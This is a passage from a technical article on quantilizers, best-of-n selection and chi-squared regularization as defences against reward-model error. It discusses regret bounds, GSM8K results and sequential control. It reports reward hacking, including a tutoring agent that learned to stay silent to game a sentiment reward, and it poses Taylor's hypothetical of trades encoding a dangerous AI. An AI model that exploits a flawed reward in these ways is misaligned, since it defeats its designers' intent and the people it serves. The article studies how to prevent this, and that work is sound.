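The regret is therefore at most 2√(C∞ε²).

C∞ can be enormous even if π* differs from the base distribution mainly on one rare action. Huang and colleagues call a limit on C∞ uniform coverage and contrast it with average coverage, a limit on C = Σ π*(a)²/γ(a). The average error under π* is at most ε√C, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The quantilizer may now also lose some stated utility to π*, but at most R × C × q/4, as shown earlier. Adding the quantilizer's own error gives

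- regret ≤ √(Cε²) + R × C × q/4 + ε/√q.

The sum of the last two terms is smallest at q = (2ε/(RC))^(2/3), where it equals about 1.19 × (RCε²)^(1/3). For small ε this is much larger than √(Cε²), so the guaranteed regret shrinks only as ε^(2/3).

Suppose R = 1 and ε = 0.01. If C∞ is 16, the quantilizer uses q = 1/16 and its regret is at most 0.08. If the designers know only that C is 16, the quantilizer uses q = 0.012 and its regret is at most 0.18.

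### What any method must lose

Huang and colleagues prove that no selection method can guarantee regret much below √(Cε²). For any method and any achievable C of at least 16, there is a case where the method's regret is at least √(Cε²)/4.

To see why, suppose the reward model gives every answer the same score. Two separate groups of answers each have a base probability of 1/C, and one of the groups is better than everything else by ε√C. The mean squared error is then ε². The scores don't indicate which group is better, so in at least one of the two cases the method picks from the better group at most half the time. In that case, a policy that always picks from the better group has coverage C and beats the method by at least half of √(Cε²).

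For best-of-n, Huang and colleagues prove that regret is at most of the order of

- R × C × ln(R/ε)/n + √(nε²).

The first term shrinks as n grows, because good answers are more likely to be among the draws. The second grows because best-of-n increasingly picks answers that the reward model overrates. With the best n, the total is on the order of (RCε² ln(R/ε))^(1/3), which is the quantilizer's limit with an extra logarithm. Huang and colleagues prove that, up to logarithmic factors, best-of-n cannot in general do better than the 2/3 power of ε, even when C is near 1.

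Under uniform coverage, best-of-n achieves regret of order √(C∞ε² ln(R/ε)). The logarithm, which is absent from the quantilizer's limit, arises because best-of-n needs somewhat more than C∞ draws. With exactly C∞ draws, it may miss the good answers by chance.

A quantilizer with a fixed q has the same 2/3-power weakness under average coverage. Let R = 1 and consider two cases:

- The stated utility is exact. One action is worth 1, the rest are worth 0, and the valuable action has a base probability of q²/4. A policy that takes it with probability q/2, and otherwise draws from the rest, has C below 2. The quantilizer takes it with probability only q/4, so its regret is q/4.
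- The top fraction q is worthless but has a slightly higher stated utility than everything else, which is worth ε/√q. The mean squared error is about ε². Sampling from the rest gives C = 1/(1 − q), and the quantilizer's regret is ε/√q.

Lowering q reduces the first regret and raises the second. The larger of the two is always at least 0.63 × ε^(2/3).

### Why χ² regularization does better

Huang and colleagues' own method, InferenceTimePessimism, avoids this weakness. It maximizes stated utility minus a penalty proportional to the χ² divergence, which equals (C(P) − 1)/2 in their notation. Here C(P) = Σ P(a)²/γ(a) is the same coverage measure applied to the agent's own rule P. The rule that maximizes this raises probabilities in proportion to how far stated utility exceeds a cutoff:

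- P(a)/γ(a) = max(0, U(a) − λ)/β,

where β sets the strength of the penalty and λ is now the cutoff that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Liu, Sun and Zheng's assumption of a known correlation between stated and true reward leads to a rule of the same form.

The penalty works well because it targets the quantity that limits the error. Under any rule P, the average error is at most ε√C(P). Since the χ² rule maximizes the penalized utility, its stated utility falls short of the better policy's by at most (β/2) × (C − C(P)). Adding the error limits for both gives

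- regret ≤ ε√C + (β/2) × (C − C(P)) + ε√C(P).

The terms that contain C(P) add up to at most ε²/(2β), whatever the value of C(P). With β = ε/√C, the regret is therefore at most 2√(Cε²). In the example with ε = 0.01 and C = 16, this bound is 0.08, which the quantilizer could guarantee only under uniform coverage.

This is consistent with the earlier result that, for any given true utility function, some fixed q does at least as well as best-of-n. That result also covers the χ² rule, since any rule whose ratio P(a)/γ(a) rises with stated utility is a quantilizer with a random q. But the best q depends on the true utility function, as in the two cases above. Designers have to choose a rule before knowing which case applies, and randomizing q protects them against both.

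The table compares five rules when stated utility is uniform. Each rule has a cap of 10, so its hidden cost is at most 10k.

| Rule | Average stated utility | KL divergence | C(P) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 0.950 | 2.30 | 10.0 |
| χ² rule, β = 0.02 | 0.933 | 1.80 | 6.7 |
| Best-of-10 | 0.909 | 1.40 | 5.3 |
| Best-of-Poisson, μ = 9 | 0.901 | 1.32 | 5.0 |
| Exponential reweighting | 0.900 | 1.30 | 5.0 |

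The quantilizer is best if designers fear hidden costs and know only the average cost. If they know the mean squared error, a lower C(P) also helps, because it lowers the limit on the error.

InferenceTimePessimism approximates the χ² rule by sampling. It draws N answers to estimate λ, then accepts one of them with probability proportional to its ratio. It needs roughly R/β draws, and further draws do not weaken its guarantee, because β rather than N determines how strongly it selects. Sampling from the exponential rule in the same way could take about e^(R/β) draws.

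The main practical difficulty is choosing β, since the best value depends on C and ε, which designers usually don't know.

### Tests on mathematics problems

Huang and colleagues compared best-of-n with InferenceTimePessimism on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. They generated about 20,000 answers per problem and used several reward models, from the weakest, OASST, with 1.4 billion parameters, to the strongest, ArmoRM, which is several times larger. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy compared with a single answer from the base model. Best-of-n used 8,192 draws.

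| Base model | Reward model | Best-of-n | InferenceTimePessimism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | OASST | −5.6 | +0.9 |
| Phi-3-Mini | ArmoRM | +13.1 | +12.4 |
| Llama-3-3B | OASST | −4.4 | +5.2 |
| Llama-3-3B | ArmoRM | +30.5 | +29.7 |
| Mistral-7B | OASST | −12.1 | +4.2 |
| Mistral-7B | ArmoRM | +63.7 | +53.2 |

With the weak reward model, best-of-n did worse than not selecting at all. With the strong one, best-of-n still helped, and the more cautious method, InferenceTimePessimism, scored about 10 points lower than best-of-n on Mistral-7B. The setup gave InferenceTimePessimism an advantage, because Huang and colleagues chose the best β for it but fixed n at a very high value for best-of-n. When they tuned n as well, the two methods performed similarly.

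They attribute this to the task, in which an answer is either right or wrong. The best policy therefore samples from the base model's right answers in their original proportions. This raises the probability of each right answer by the same factor, so C equals C∞. Theory then predicts that both best-of-n and a quantilizer with q equal to the base model's success rate are nearly optimal. Tasks with many grades of quality would better test the χ² rule's advantage.

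Aminian and colleagues also found that results depended on the reward model. They had a small model, OLMo-2 1B, answer prompts from a safety dataset, and another language model judged the answers. With a weak reward model, quality fell as n grew, and soft best-of-n reduced the drop.

### Where true utility peaks

Khalaf and colleagues present a theorem that, as n grows, expected true utility under best-of-n or Best-of-Poisson either moves in one direction or changes direction exactly once. If it rises and then falls, they call the turning point the hacking threshold.

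The theorem is stated for any bounded true utility, which is too general. Suppose that, from the lowest-ranked action to the highest, true utility is 0 for the first 50%, 1 for the next 40%, 0 for the next 9.9% and 1 for the top 0.1%. Best-of-n's average true utility rises to 0.61 at n = 3, falls to about 0.05 near n = 45, and then climbs towards 1. The theorem holds if true utility changes direction at most once along the ranking, as in the usual picture of a score that fails only at the top.

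Lowering q raises a quantilizer's average true utility as long as the actions it drops are worse than the current average. The average therefore peaks at the q where the next action to be dropped has a true utility equal to the average of those the quantilizer keeps.

For example, suppose stated utility is uniform between 0 and 1 under the base distribution and is accurate except for the top 5% of actions, which are worth nothing. Sampling from the base distribution gives an expected true utility of 0.45. Best-of-n peaks at 0.62 with n = 4, and a quantilizer peaks at 0.69 with q = 0.31. The quantilizer does better because best-of-n in effect picks q at random, often far from the best value.

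HedgeTune, Khalaf and colleagues' algorithm for finding the threshold, needs a sample of answers with known true rewards. It converts the scores to ranks and calculates where the average true reward stops rising. Designers could use the same data to choose q by calculating the average true reward of the top-scoring fraction q of answers for each value of q. Neither calculation would reveal a harm too rare to appear in the sample.

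Their first experiment used 60,000 answers to a single summarization prompt. They set the true reward equal to the reward model's score except for the highest-scoring answers, where they made the true reward fall as the score rose. When only the top 5% of answers were changed this way, soft best-of-n with a tuned λ achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n from about n = 50 onwards.

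In a more realistic experiment, Khalaf and colleagues used an established reward model, AlpacaRM, as the true reward. They trained much smaller reward models to imitate its preferences, in some runs with a quarter of the training labels corrupted, and scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. In some runs, true reward rose and then fell as selection grew stronger, and tuning n or λ recovered the peak. In others, the small model's scores conflicted with AlpacaRM's from the start, and it was best to copy the base model.

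In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton suggest a mechanism for the decline. If longer answers are always better in the training data, a reward model may learn to favour length even when extra length no longer helps. They found that this problem was smaller in larger reward models.

Kwa and colleagues also checked their results on light- and heavy-tailed errors by simulating best-of-n with up to 65,536 draws. With normally distributed errors, true utility kept rising with n. With errors from a heavy-tailed Lévy distribution, true utility never rose significantly above the base average. The Lévy distribution has infinite variance, so no finite ε² exists and the limits based on squared error don't apply.

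### Newer versions of best-of-n

In 2026, researchers mostly tried to make the score or the selection rule more pessimistic about unfamiliar answers. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) lower each answer's score based on how unusual it is. They train a small network on the base model's ordinary answers to predict the reward model's internal features. The network predicts poorly on unusual answers, so they subtract a multiple of its error from the score and choose the answer with the highest adjusted score.

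They tested this with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the OASST reward model and up to 512 draws. The table gives peak accuracy over all values of n, followed by accuracy at n = 512, in percent.

| Task | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3, then 71.5 | 82.6, then 81.1 | 81.3, then 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5, then 8.5 | 12.3, then 10.1 | 13.6, then 11.9 |
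| BigBench-Hard | 17.3, then 1.7 | 18.5, then 11.0 | 22.9, then 22.1 |

The penalty reduced the decline on all three tasks, although Yu and colleagues trained the network only on GSM8K. Choosing the most ordinary answer without a reward model worked best on the two harder tasks. Part of the gain may come from format. In one of their examples, the reward model gave the higher score to a long, wrong answer that ignored the required format, while the penalty favoured a short, correct one that followed it.

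This method changes how the draws are ranked, but it still outputs one of n draws, so its expected hidden cost is still at most nk. A quantilizer could use the same corrected scores.

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, question the use of squared error because people usually train reward models on comparisons between answers, so a true numerical reward may not exist. They instead measure success by win rate, the chance of beating a random answer from the base model, and the reward model's error by how often it misorders two such answers. By these measures, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal up to constant factors.

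The quantilizer has a simple guarantee in this setting. If the reward model orders every pair correctly, the quantilizer's win rate is 1 − q/2. Otherwise, the share of base answers that the reward model misorders against a given answer acts as a hidden cost. Its base average is the error rate e, so

- win rate ≥ 1 − q/2 − e/q.

If the reward model misorders 0.5% of pairs, the best q is 0.1 and the quantilizer's win rate is at least 0.90. The same calculation for best-of-n gives n = 13 and a win rate of at least 0.86. The quantilizer's guarantee is weak for less accurate reward models, and it exceeds the 0.50 achieved by copying the base model only if the reward model misorders fewer than one pair in eight.

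Best-of-n still gets worse if n is too large, so Sriraman and Block penalize any probability a rule gives an answer beyond M times its base probability. Their method is as good as a well-tuned best-of-n and doesn't get worse with more draws. They prove that the χ² rule can do arbitrarily worse than theirs on win rate. The penalized quantity is the worst-case loss E from earlier, with M in place of 1/q. If the penalty per unit of excess probability is larger than the range of utility, exceeding the limit never increases expected utility minus the penalty, and the exact maximizer of that difference is a quantilizer with q = 1/M.

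The right amount of pessimism may differ between prompts. In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) use the scores for each prompt to estimate how common near-maximal scores are, with the same power law as for near-optimal mass. Their method moves towards exponential reweighting when such scores are rare and towards the χ² rule when they are common. They report that it outperforms fixed methods on mathematics, multiple-choice and human-preference tests.

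An agent can also be too pessimistic. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) considers an agent that gives each answer the lowest reward consistent with its training data. In one example, two candidate answers both get zero because each is bad under some reward function that fits the data, so the agent can't use the scores to find the good one.

More labels can reduce the error itself, if designers collect them on the right answers. Labels on ordinary answers provide little information about the rare, high-scoring ones that a selective rule picks. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) proves a regret bound for further training on an imperfect score after correcting it with true labels. The bound depends on the remaining error and on how well the labelled answers cover the policies that training might produce, so the method takes that coverage into account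 when choosing which answers to label. For a quantilizer, labelling answers drawn from its own top fraction would measure the error on those answers directly, without the factor of 1/√q.

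## What happens over many decisions

An agent that quantilizes each of T decisions separately can make a sequence of actions up to (1/q)^T times as probable as under the base distribution. With q = 0.1 and ten decisions, that factor is 10 billion. An agent that quantilizes over whole sequences limits the factor to 1/q, but if the decisions are independent, it gains less per decision as the number of decisions grows.

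### Separate and joint quantilizing

Suppose the base distribution makes each decision independently, so a sequence's base probability is the product of its actions' base probabilities. Separate quantilizing multiplies each of these by at most 1/q, so

- Q(a₁, …, a_T) ≤ (γ(a₁)/q) × … × (γ(a_T)/q) = (1/q)^T × γ(a₁, …, a_T).

A joint quantilizer ranks whole sequences of actions by their total stated utility and samples from the top fraction q. The original proof then applies to sequences instead of single actions, and the cap is 1/q.

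Taylor compares the two methods with a pair of games. In each, the agent names a number between 0 and 1 and gains that much utility, and the base distribution is uniform. With q = 0.125, quantilizing each game separately draws both numbers from 0.875 to 1. Each number averages 0.9375, for a total of 1.875 out of a possible 2, and any pair is at most 8² = 64 times as likely as under the base distribution.

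Joint quantilizing with the same q keeps every pair that adds up to at least 1.5. These pairs form a triangle in the corner of the unit square, with two sides of 0.5 and an area of 0.125. Each number in these pairs is on average 0.5/3 below 1, so the average total is 2 − 2 × 0.5/3 = 1.667. The cap on pairs is 1/0.125 = 8.

The harm reaches both caps if all of it comes from pairs in which both numbers exceed 0.875. The base distribution produces such a pair one time in 64, the joint quantilizer one time in eight, and the separate quantilizer every time.

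Most of the difference in utility comes from the size of the cap, as the table shows.

| Method | Cap on pairs | Average total utility |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of the base distribution | 1 | 1 |
| Separate, q = 0.354 in each game | 8 | 1.646 |
| Joint, q = 0.125 | 8 | 1.667 |
| Separate, q = 0.125 in each game | 64 | 1.875 |
| Joint, q = 1/64 | 64 | 1.882 |

A joint quantilizer can still choose its actions one at a time. It weights each action by its base probability times the chance that continuing with the base distribution would reach the threshold. In Taylor's games, a first number x leaves a chance of x − 0.5 that the total reaches 1.5, so the agent picks x between 0.5 and 1 with probability proportional to x − 0.5. It then picks the second number uniformly between 1.5 − x and 1, so that the total is at least 1.5. If the first number is 0.9, for example, the second can be anything from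 0.6 to 1.

The agent therefore has to remember how much utility it has already collected, which *Scalable Soft Optimization* says complicates ordinary reinforcement learning methods. The step-by-step method also works only if the agent's actions fully determine the outcome. In a random environment, an exact quantilizer would have to rank complete policies by expected utility, and Kolb considers it infeasible to break that ranking into separate choices of action.

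### The vanishing gain per decision

Joint quantilizing at q = 0.125 gives up about a tenth of the utility that separate quantilizing achieves with two decisions, and far more with many. Suppose the T decisions are independent and each one's stated utility has the normal-like tail assumed earlier, with parameter σ. Then the base average of e^(λ × (total utility − its mean)) is a product of T averages, each at most e^(λ²σ²/2), so it is at most e^(Tλ²σ²/2). Total utility therefore also has a normal-like tail, with parameter σ√T.

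The earlier ceiling then limits the gain in total utility to σ√T × √(2 ln(1/q)) for any rule with a cap of 1/q on sequences. Dividing by T gives

- gain per decision ≤ σ√(2 ln(1/q)/T).

The table shows this ceiling for an overall q of 0.01, along with the exact gains when utility is normally distributed. The last column is for an agent that quantilizes each decision separately but mildly enough to keep the cap on whole sequences at 100.

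| Decisions | Ceiling per decision | Joint quantilizing | Separate quantilizing, same cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.03σ | 2.67σ | 2.67σ |
| 10 | 0.96σ | 0.84σ | 0.60σ |
| 100 | 0.30σ | 0.27σ | 0.10σ |
| 10,000 | 0.03σ | 0.027σ | 0.0016σ |

The total gain from joint quantilizing still rises with the number of decisions, but only in proportion to the square root of that number. Over 100 decisions, the agent gains 10 times as much as over one. Quantilizing each decision separately with q = 0.01 would gain 100 times as much, but the cap would be 100^100.

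To keep a constant gain g per decision, designers need

- 1/q ≥ e^(Tg²/(2σ²)).

Gaining half a standard deviation on each of 100 decisions therefore requires a cap of at least about 270,000, and gaining one standard deviation on each requires a cap of at least 5 × 10^21. Designers could not realistically achieve a base cost low enough to make the second cap useful.

The same choice arises with language models, because a long answer is a sequence of decisions about what to write next. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* proves that when a sequence's reward is the sum of rewards for its independent parts, the number of draws best-of-n needs for a meaningful gain grows exponentially with the sequence's length. This is because the average reward of a long sequence is nearly always close to the overall mean.

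Developers can avoid this by selecting block by block. The model writes several versions of the next few words, keeps the best and continues from there. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) describes this as effectively comparing exponentially many complete answers, with a KL divergence expected to grow in proportion to the number of selections.

In an experiment in *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025), choosing among four versions of each 16-token block (a token is a word or part of a word) earned a higher worst-case reward than choosing among 16 complete answers of 256 tokens. But a 256-token answer contains 16 blocks, so the cap for the whole answer is 4^16, or about 4 billion, when choosing block by block, compared with 16 when choosing among complete answers.

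For agents that carry out long tasks, selecting at each turn is also more practical, because choosing among N complete attempts would require running the environment N times. *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026) studies agents that generate N candidate actions at each turn and let a language model pick one before anything is executed. With N = 4 and 50 turns, however, selecting at every turn can make a whole attempt up to about 10^30 times as likely as it would be without selection, whereas choosing among 4 complete attempts can make it at most 4 times as likely.

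### When one choice affects all the others

The gain per decision may not shrink to zero as the number of decisions grows if the decisions are correlated under the base distribution. Suppose people differ in skill, and their average utilities per decision are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.3σ. A joint quantilizer with q = 0.01 then mostly samples sequences that skilled people would produce, in effect choosing once whom to imitate and benefiting at every decision. Its gain per decision approaches 2.67 × 0.3σ ≈ 0.8σ.

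An agent can also make a lasting switch to bad behaviour. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, trained a language model to play a teacher and rewarded it for positive sentiment in a simulated student's replies. They limited the agent's total KL divergence from the base model to 10 or 20 nats (units of the natural logarithm) per conversation. A quantilizer's KL divergence is 10 nats when q is about one in 22,000, and 20 nats when q is about one in 500 million.

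With an allowance of 20 nats, the agent used much of it early and settled into saying nothing. The student then usually said nothing either, which the reward model scored as neutral (0.5 out of 1). After a few silent turns, the base model also predicted more silence, so staying silent used very little of the remaining allowance. Another language model compared the transcripts and rated the base model's teaching as better 89% of the time.

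When Cohen and colleagues lengthened the conversations but kept the total allowance the same, silent turns stayed about equally frequent with an allowance of 10 nats and became more frequent with 20. If the turns had been independent, the added length would have reduced the agent's influence on each turn. The researchers recommend that developers consider the total divergence over a conversation rather than per token.

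The experiment limited KL divergence rather than imposing the probability cap, and some sequences can exceed the cap even when KL divergence is small. But a quantilizer over whole conversations could make the same kind of switch if the base model gave it enough probability. The k/q limit would still hold with k measured under the base model, but k may be much larger under the model than under the people it imitates. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations would contain a teacher who repeatedly ignored a student in this way.

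They also prove a more general result about an idealized imitator that averages over every computable explanation of the people's behaviour. This imitator assigns some probability to people acting very differently after an unprecedented event, and that probability is fairly high when the new behaviour is simple. After a simple unprecedented event, an agent can therefore switch to a nearly maximizing policy while adding only a fixed amount of KL divergence from the imitator, however many decisions follow. The proof shows that the imitator assigns at least a minimum share of its probability to that policy, so a similar argument should apply to a joint quantilizer with a small enough q. No practical system is an imitator of this kind, and the experiment tested only parts of the theory.

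### Harms that add up and harms in the pattern

Designers can keep both the large gains of separate quantilizing and the 1/q limit if hidden costs add up across independent decisions. Let kᵢ be the base cost of decision i. Separate quantilizing limits that decision's expected cost to kᵢ/q, so the expected total is at most

- k₁/q + … + k_T/q = (k₁ + … + k_T)/q.

Quantilizing each decision separately limits the total cost to 1/q times the total base cost, however many decisions there are. In Taylor's two games, quantilizing separately with q = 0.125 would earn 1.875, with a limit of only eight times the base cost.

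To show how this assumption can fail, Taylor imagines a program that buys or sells one share of Google every minute. The base distribution is a fair coin flip. Another computer records each purchase as a 0 and each sale as a 1, and after a million minutes it runs the resulting file as a program. If the trades happen to encode a dangerous AI, this starts it.

An agent that deliberately spelled out this code would make each trade at most twice as likely as the coin flip does. Designers who assumed that the harm from each trade simply adds up would therefore conclude that the agent could do at most twice as much harm as the base distribution. But the base distribution produces that sequence with probability 2^−1,000,000, while the agent produces it every time.

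Taylor doesn't expect quantilizing each trade separately to lead to this outcome, because an agent that ranks each trade by its own profit has no reason to write a program. The danger is greater if the agent ranks each trade by its long-run effects. If each trade offers two equally likely actions and q = 0.5, a quantilizer always takes the better one, so it would maximize over the whole sequence of a million trades and would write the program if that gave the highest stated utility.

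Taylor left open whether some assumption about cost could allow separate quantilizing while ruling out the trading disaster. In one intermediate case, the total cost is a sum of nonnegative terms, each of which depends on at most b independent decisions. Separate quantilizing raises the probability of any combination of b actions by at most a factor of (1/q)^b, so the expected cost is at most (1/q)^b times the base cost. If q = 0.1 and harm comes only from pairs of actions, the expected cost is at most 100 times the base cost, however many decisions there are. To cover the trading example, b would have to be a million.

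Additive costs are also not enough if one action changes the situation the agent faces next. Suppose people let a machine overheat with probability 0.001 per minute and, when it is too hot, start cooling it with probability 0.5 per minute. The machine is then too hot about 0.2% of the time. An agent that prefers a hot machine and uses q = 0.5 for each decision lets it overheat with probability 0.002 per minute and never cools it. No action is more than twice as probable as under the base distribution, but the machine is eventually always too hot, which is about 500 times as often. If every overheated minute does the same harm, the expected cost per minute also rises about 500-fold.

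In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) found a similar effect in a simulator of diabetes patients. The stated reward put too much weight on the cost of insulin. An agent that gave slightly less insulin at each step kept its action probabilities close to the base policy's, but the patient's glucose ended up far outside the healthy range.

They therefore compared two ways of keeping an agent close to a base policy. One penalizes differences in action probabilities, and the other penalizes differences in how often the agent visits each state-action pair. Both used the χ² divergence. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs at each method's best penalty strength. Higher is better. The traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

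| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | Penalty on action probabilities | Penalty on visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic response | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.29 | −11.17 |
| Glucose monitoring | −72.6 | −599.0 | −74.8 | −47.6 |
| Tomato-watering grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.24 | 9.17 |

Penalizing visits did better than penalizing action probabilities in all four environments, and in two of them penalizing action probabilities gave no improvement over the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that almost no limit on action probabilities alone can guarantee a minimum true reward in general. They did not test a cap on visits, which an extension of quantilizing to sequential decisions would use.

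### Quantilal control

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, developed that extension for finite Markov decision processes, which have a finite number of states and in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. The agent receives a known reward R(s) for each state s and gives later rewards less weight. Kosoy assumes that the hidden cost has the same form, with an unknown, nonnegative penalty for each state, and that the penalties average at most k under a base policy.

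Let d(s) be the share of its time that the agent spends in state s, with later times weighted less, and let d₀(s) be the same share under the base policy. In the worst case, all the penalty lies on the state whose share the agent raises by the largest factor. The guaranteed value of a policy is therefore

- Σ d(s)R(s) − k × (the largest ratio of d(s) to d₀(s)).

Kosoy calls a policy that maximizes this quantity quantilal. If an agent could divide its time among states however it liked, the best choice would be an ordinary quantilizer over states, with 1/q equal to the largest ratio. But an agent often has to pass through poor states to reach good ones, so the quantilal policy usually doesn't correspond to sampling from a top fraction. Like the sequential agent of Everitt and colleagues, it considers which states a policy relies on for its reward.

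In the overheating example, suppose the stated reward is 1 for a hot minute and 0 otherwise, and later minutes count almost as much as earlier ones. Keeping the machine hot raises the hot state's share of time about 500-fold, so the guaranteed value is about 1 − 500k. The quantilal policy keeps the machine hot if k is below about 0.002 and otherwise copies the base policy. With k = 0.001, it guarantees a value of about 0.5.

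Kosoy proves that some quantilal policy is always Markov, meaning its choices depend only on the time and the current state. For any policy that uses the full history, there is a Markov policy that takes each action as often, on average, as the original does at each time and in each state. It also visits the states as often as the original, and the guaranteed value depends only on these frequencies. If the weight on future rewards shrinks by a constant factor per step, some quantilal policy is also stationary, so its choices don't depend on the time either.

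Ordinary optimal policies share these properties and can also be deterministic, but a quantilal policy may have to randomize. Kosoy also shows that if the base policy is stationary, the guaranteed value converges as the agent becomes more patient.

An agent can compute a quantilal policy in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem's description. The shares of time that a policy can achieve satisfy a set of linear equations, and capping the ratios adds one linear inequality for each state. Finding the best policy is therefore a linear program, which known algorithms solve in polynomial time.

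These results don't include a formula for the utility lost, but the definition implies a limit on it. Let m be the largest ratio of d(s) to d₀(s) under an ordinary optimal policy. That policy guarantees its stated reward minus km, and the quantilal policy guarantees at least as much. Since the quantilal policy's own largest ratio is at least 1, its average stated reward falls short of the optimum by at most

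- k × (m − 1).

If k = 0.001 and the optimal policy visits no state more than 50 times as often as the base policy does (m = 50), the loss is at most 0.049 per step on average. The number of decisions affects this limit only through m, so a quantilal policy can avoid the vanishing gain that a fixed cap on whole sequences causes. If the optimal policy depends on a state that the base policy never visits, m is infinite and the limit is useless.

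The guarantee covers only harms that depend on the current state. In the trading example, the state would have to include the file written so far, which would make at least 2^1,000,000 states. An algorithm whose running time is polynomial in the number of states would then be useless. The ratio for the state that contains the dangerous program would also equal the astronomically large cap on whole sequences.
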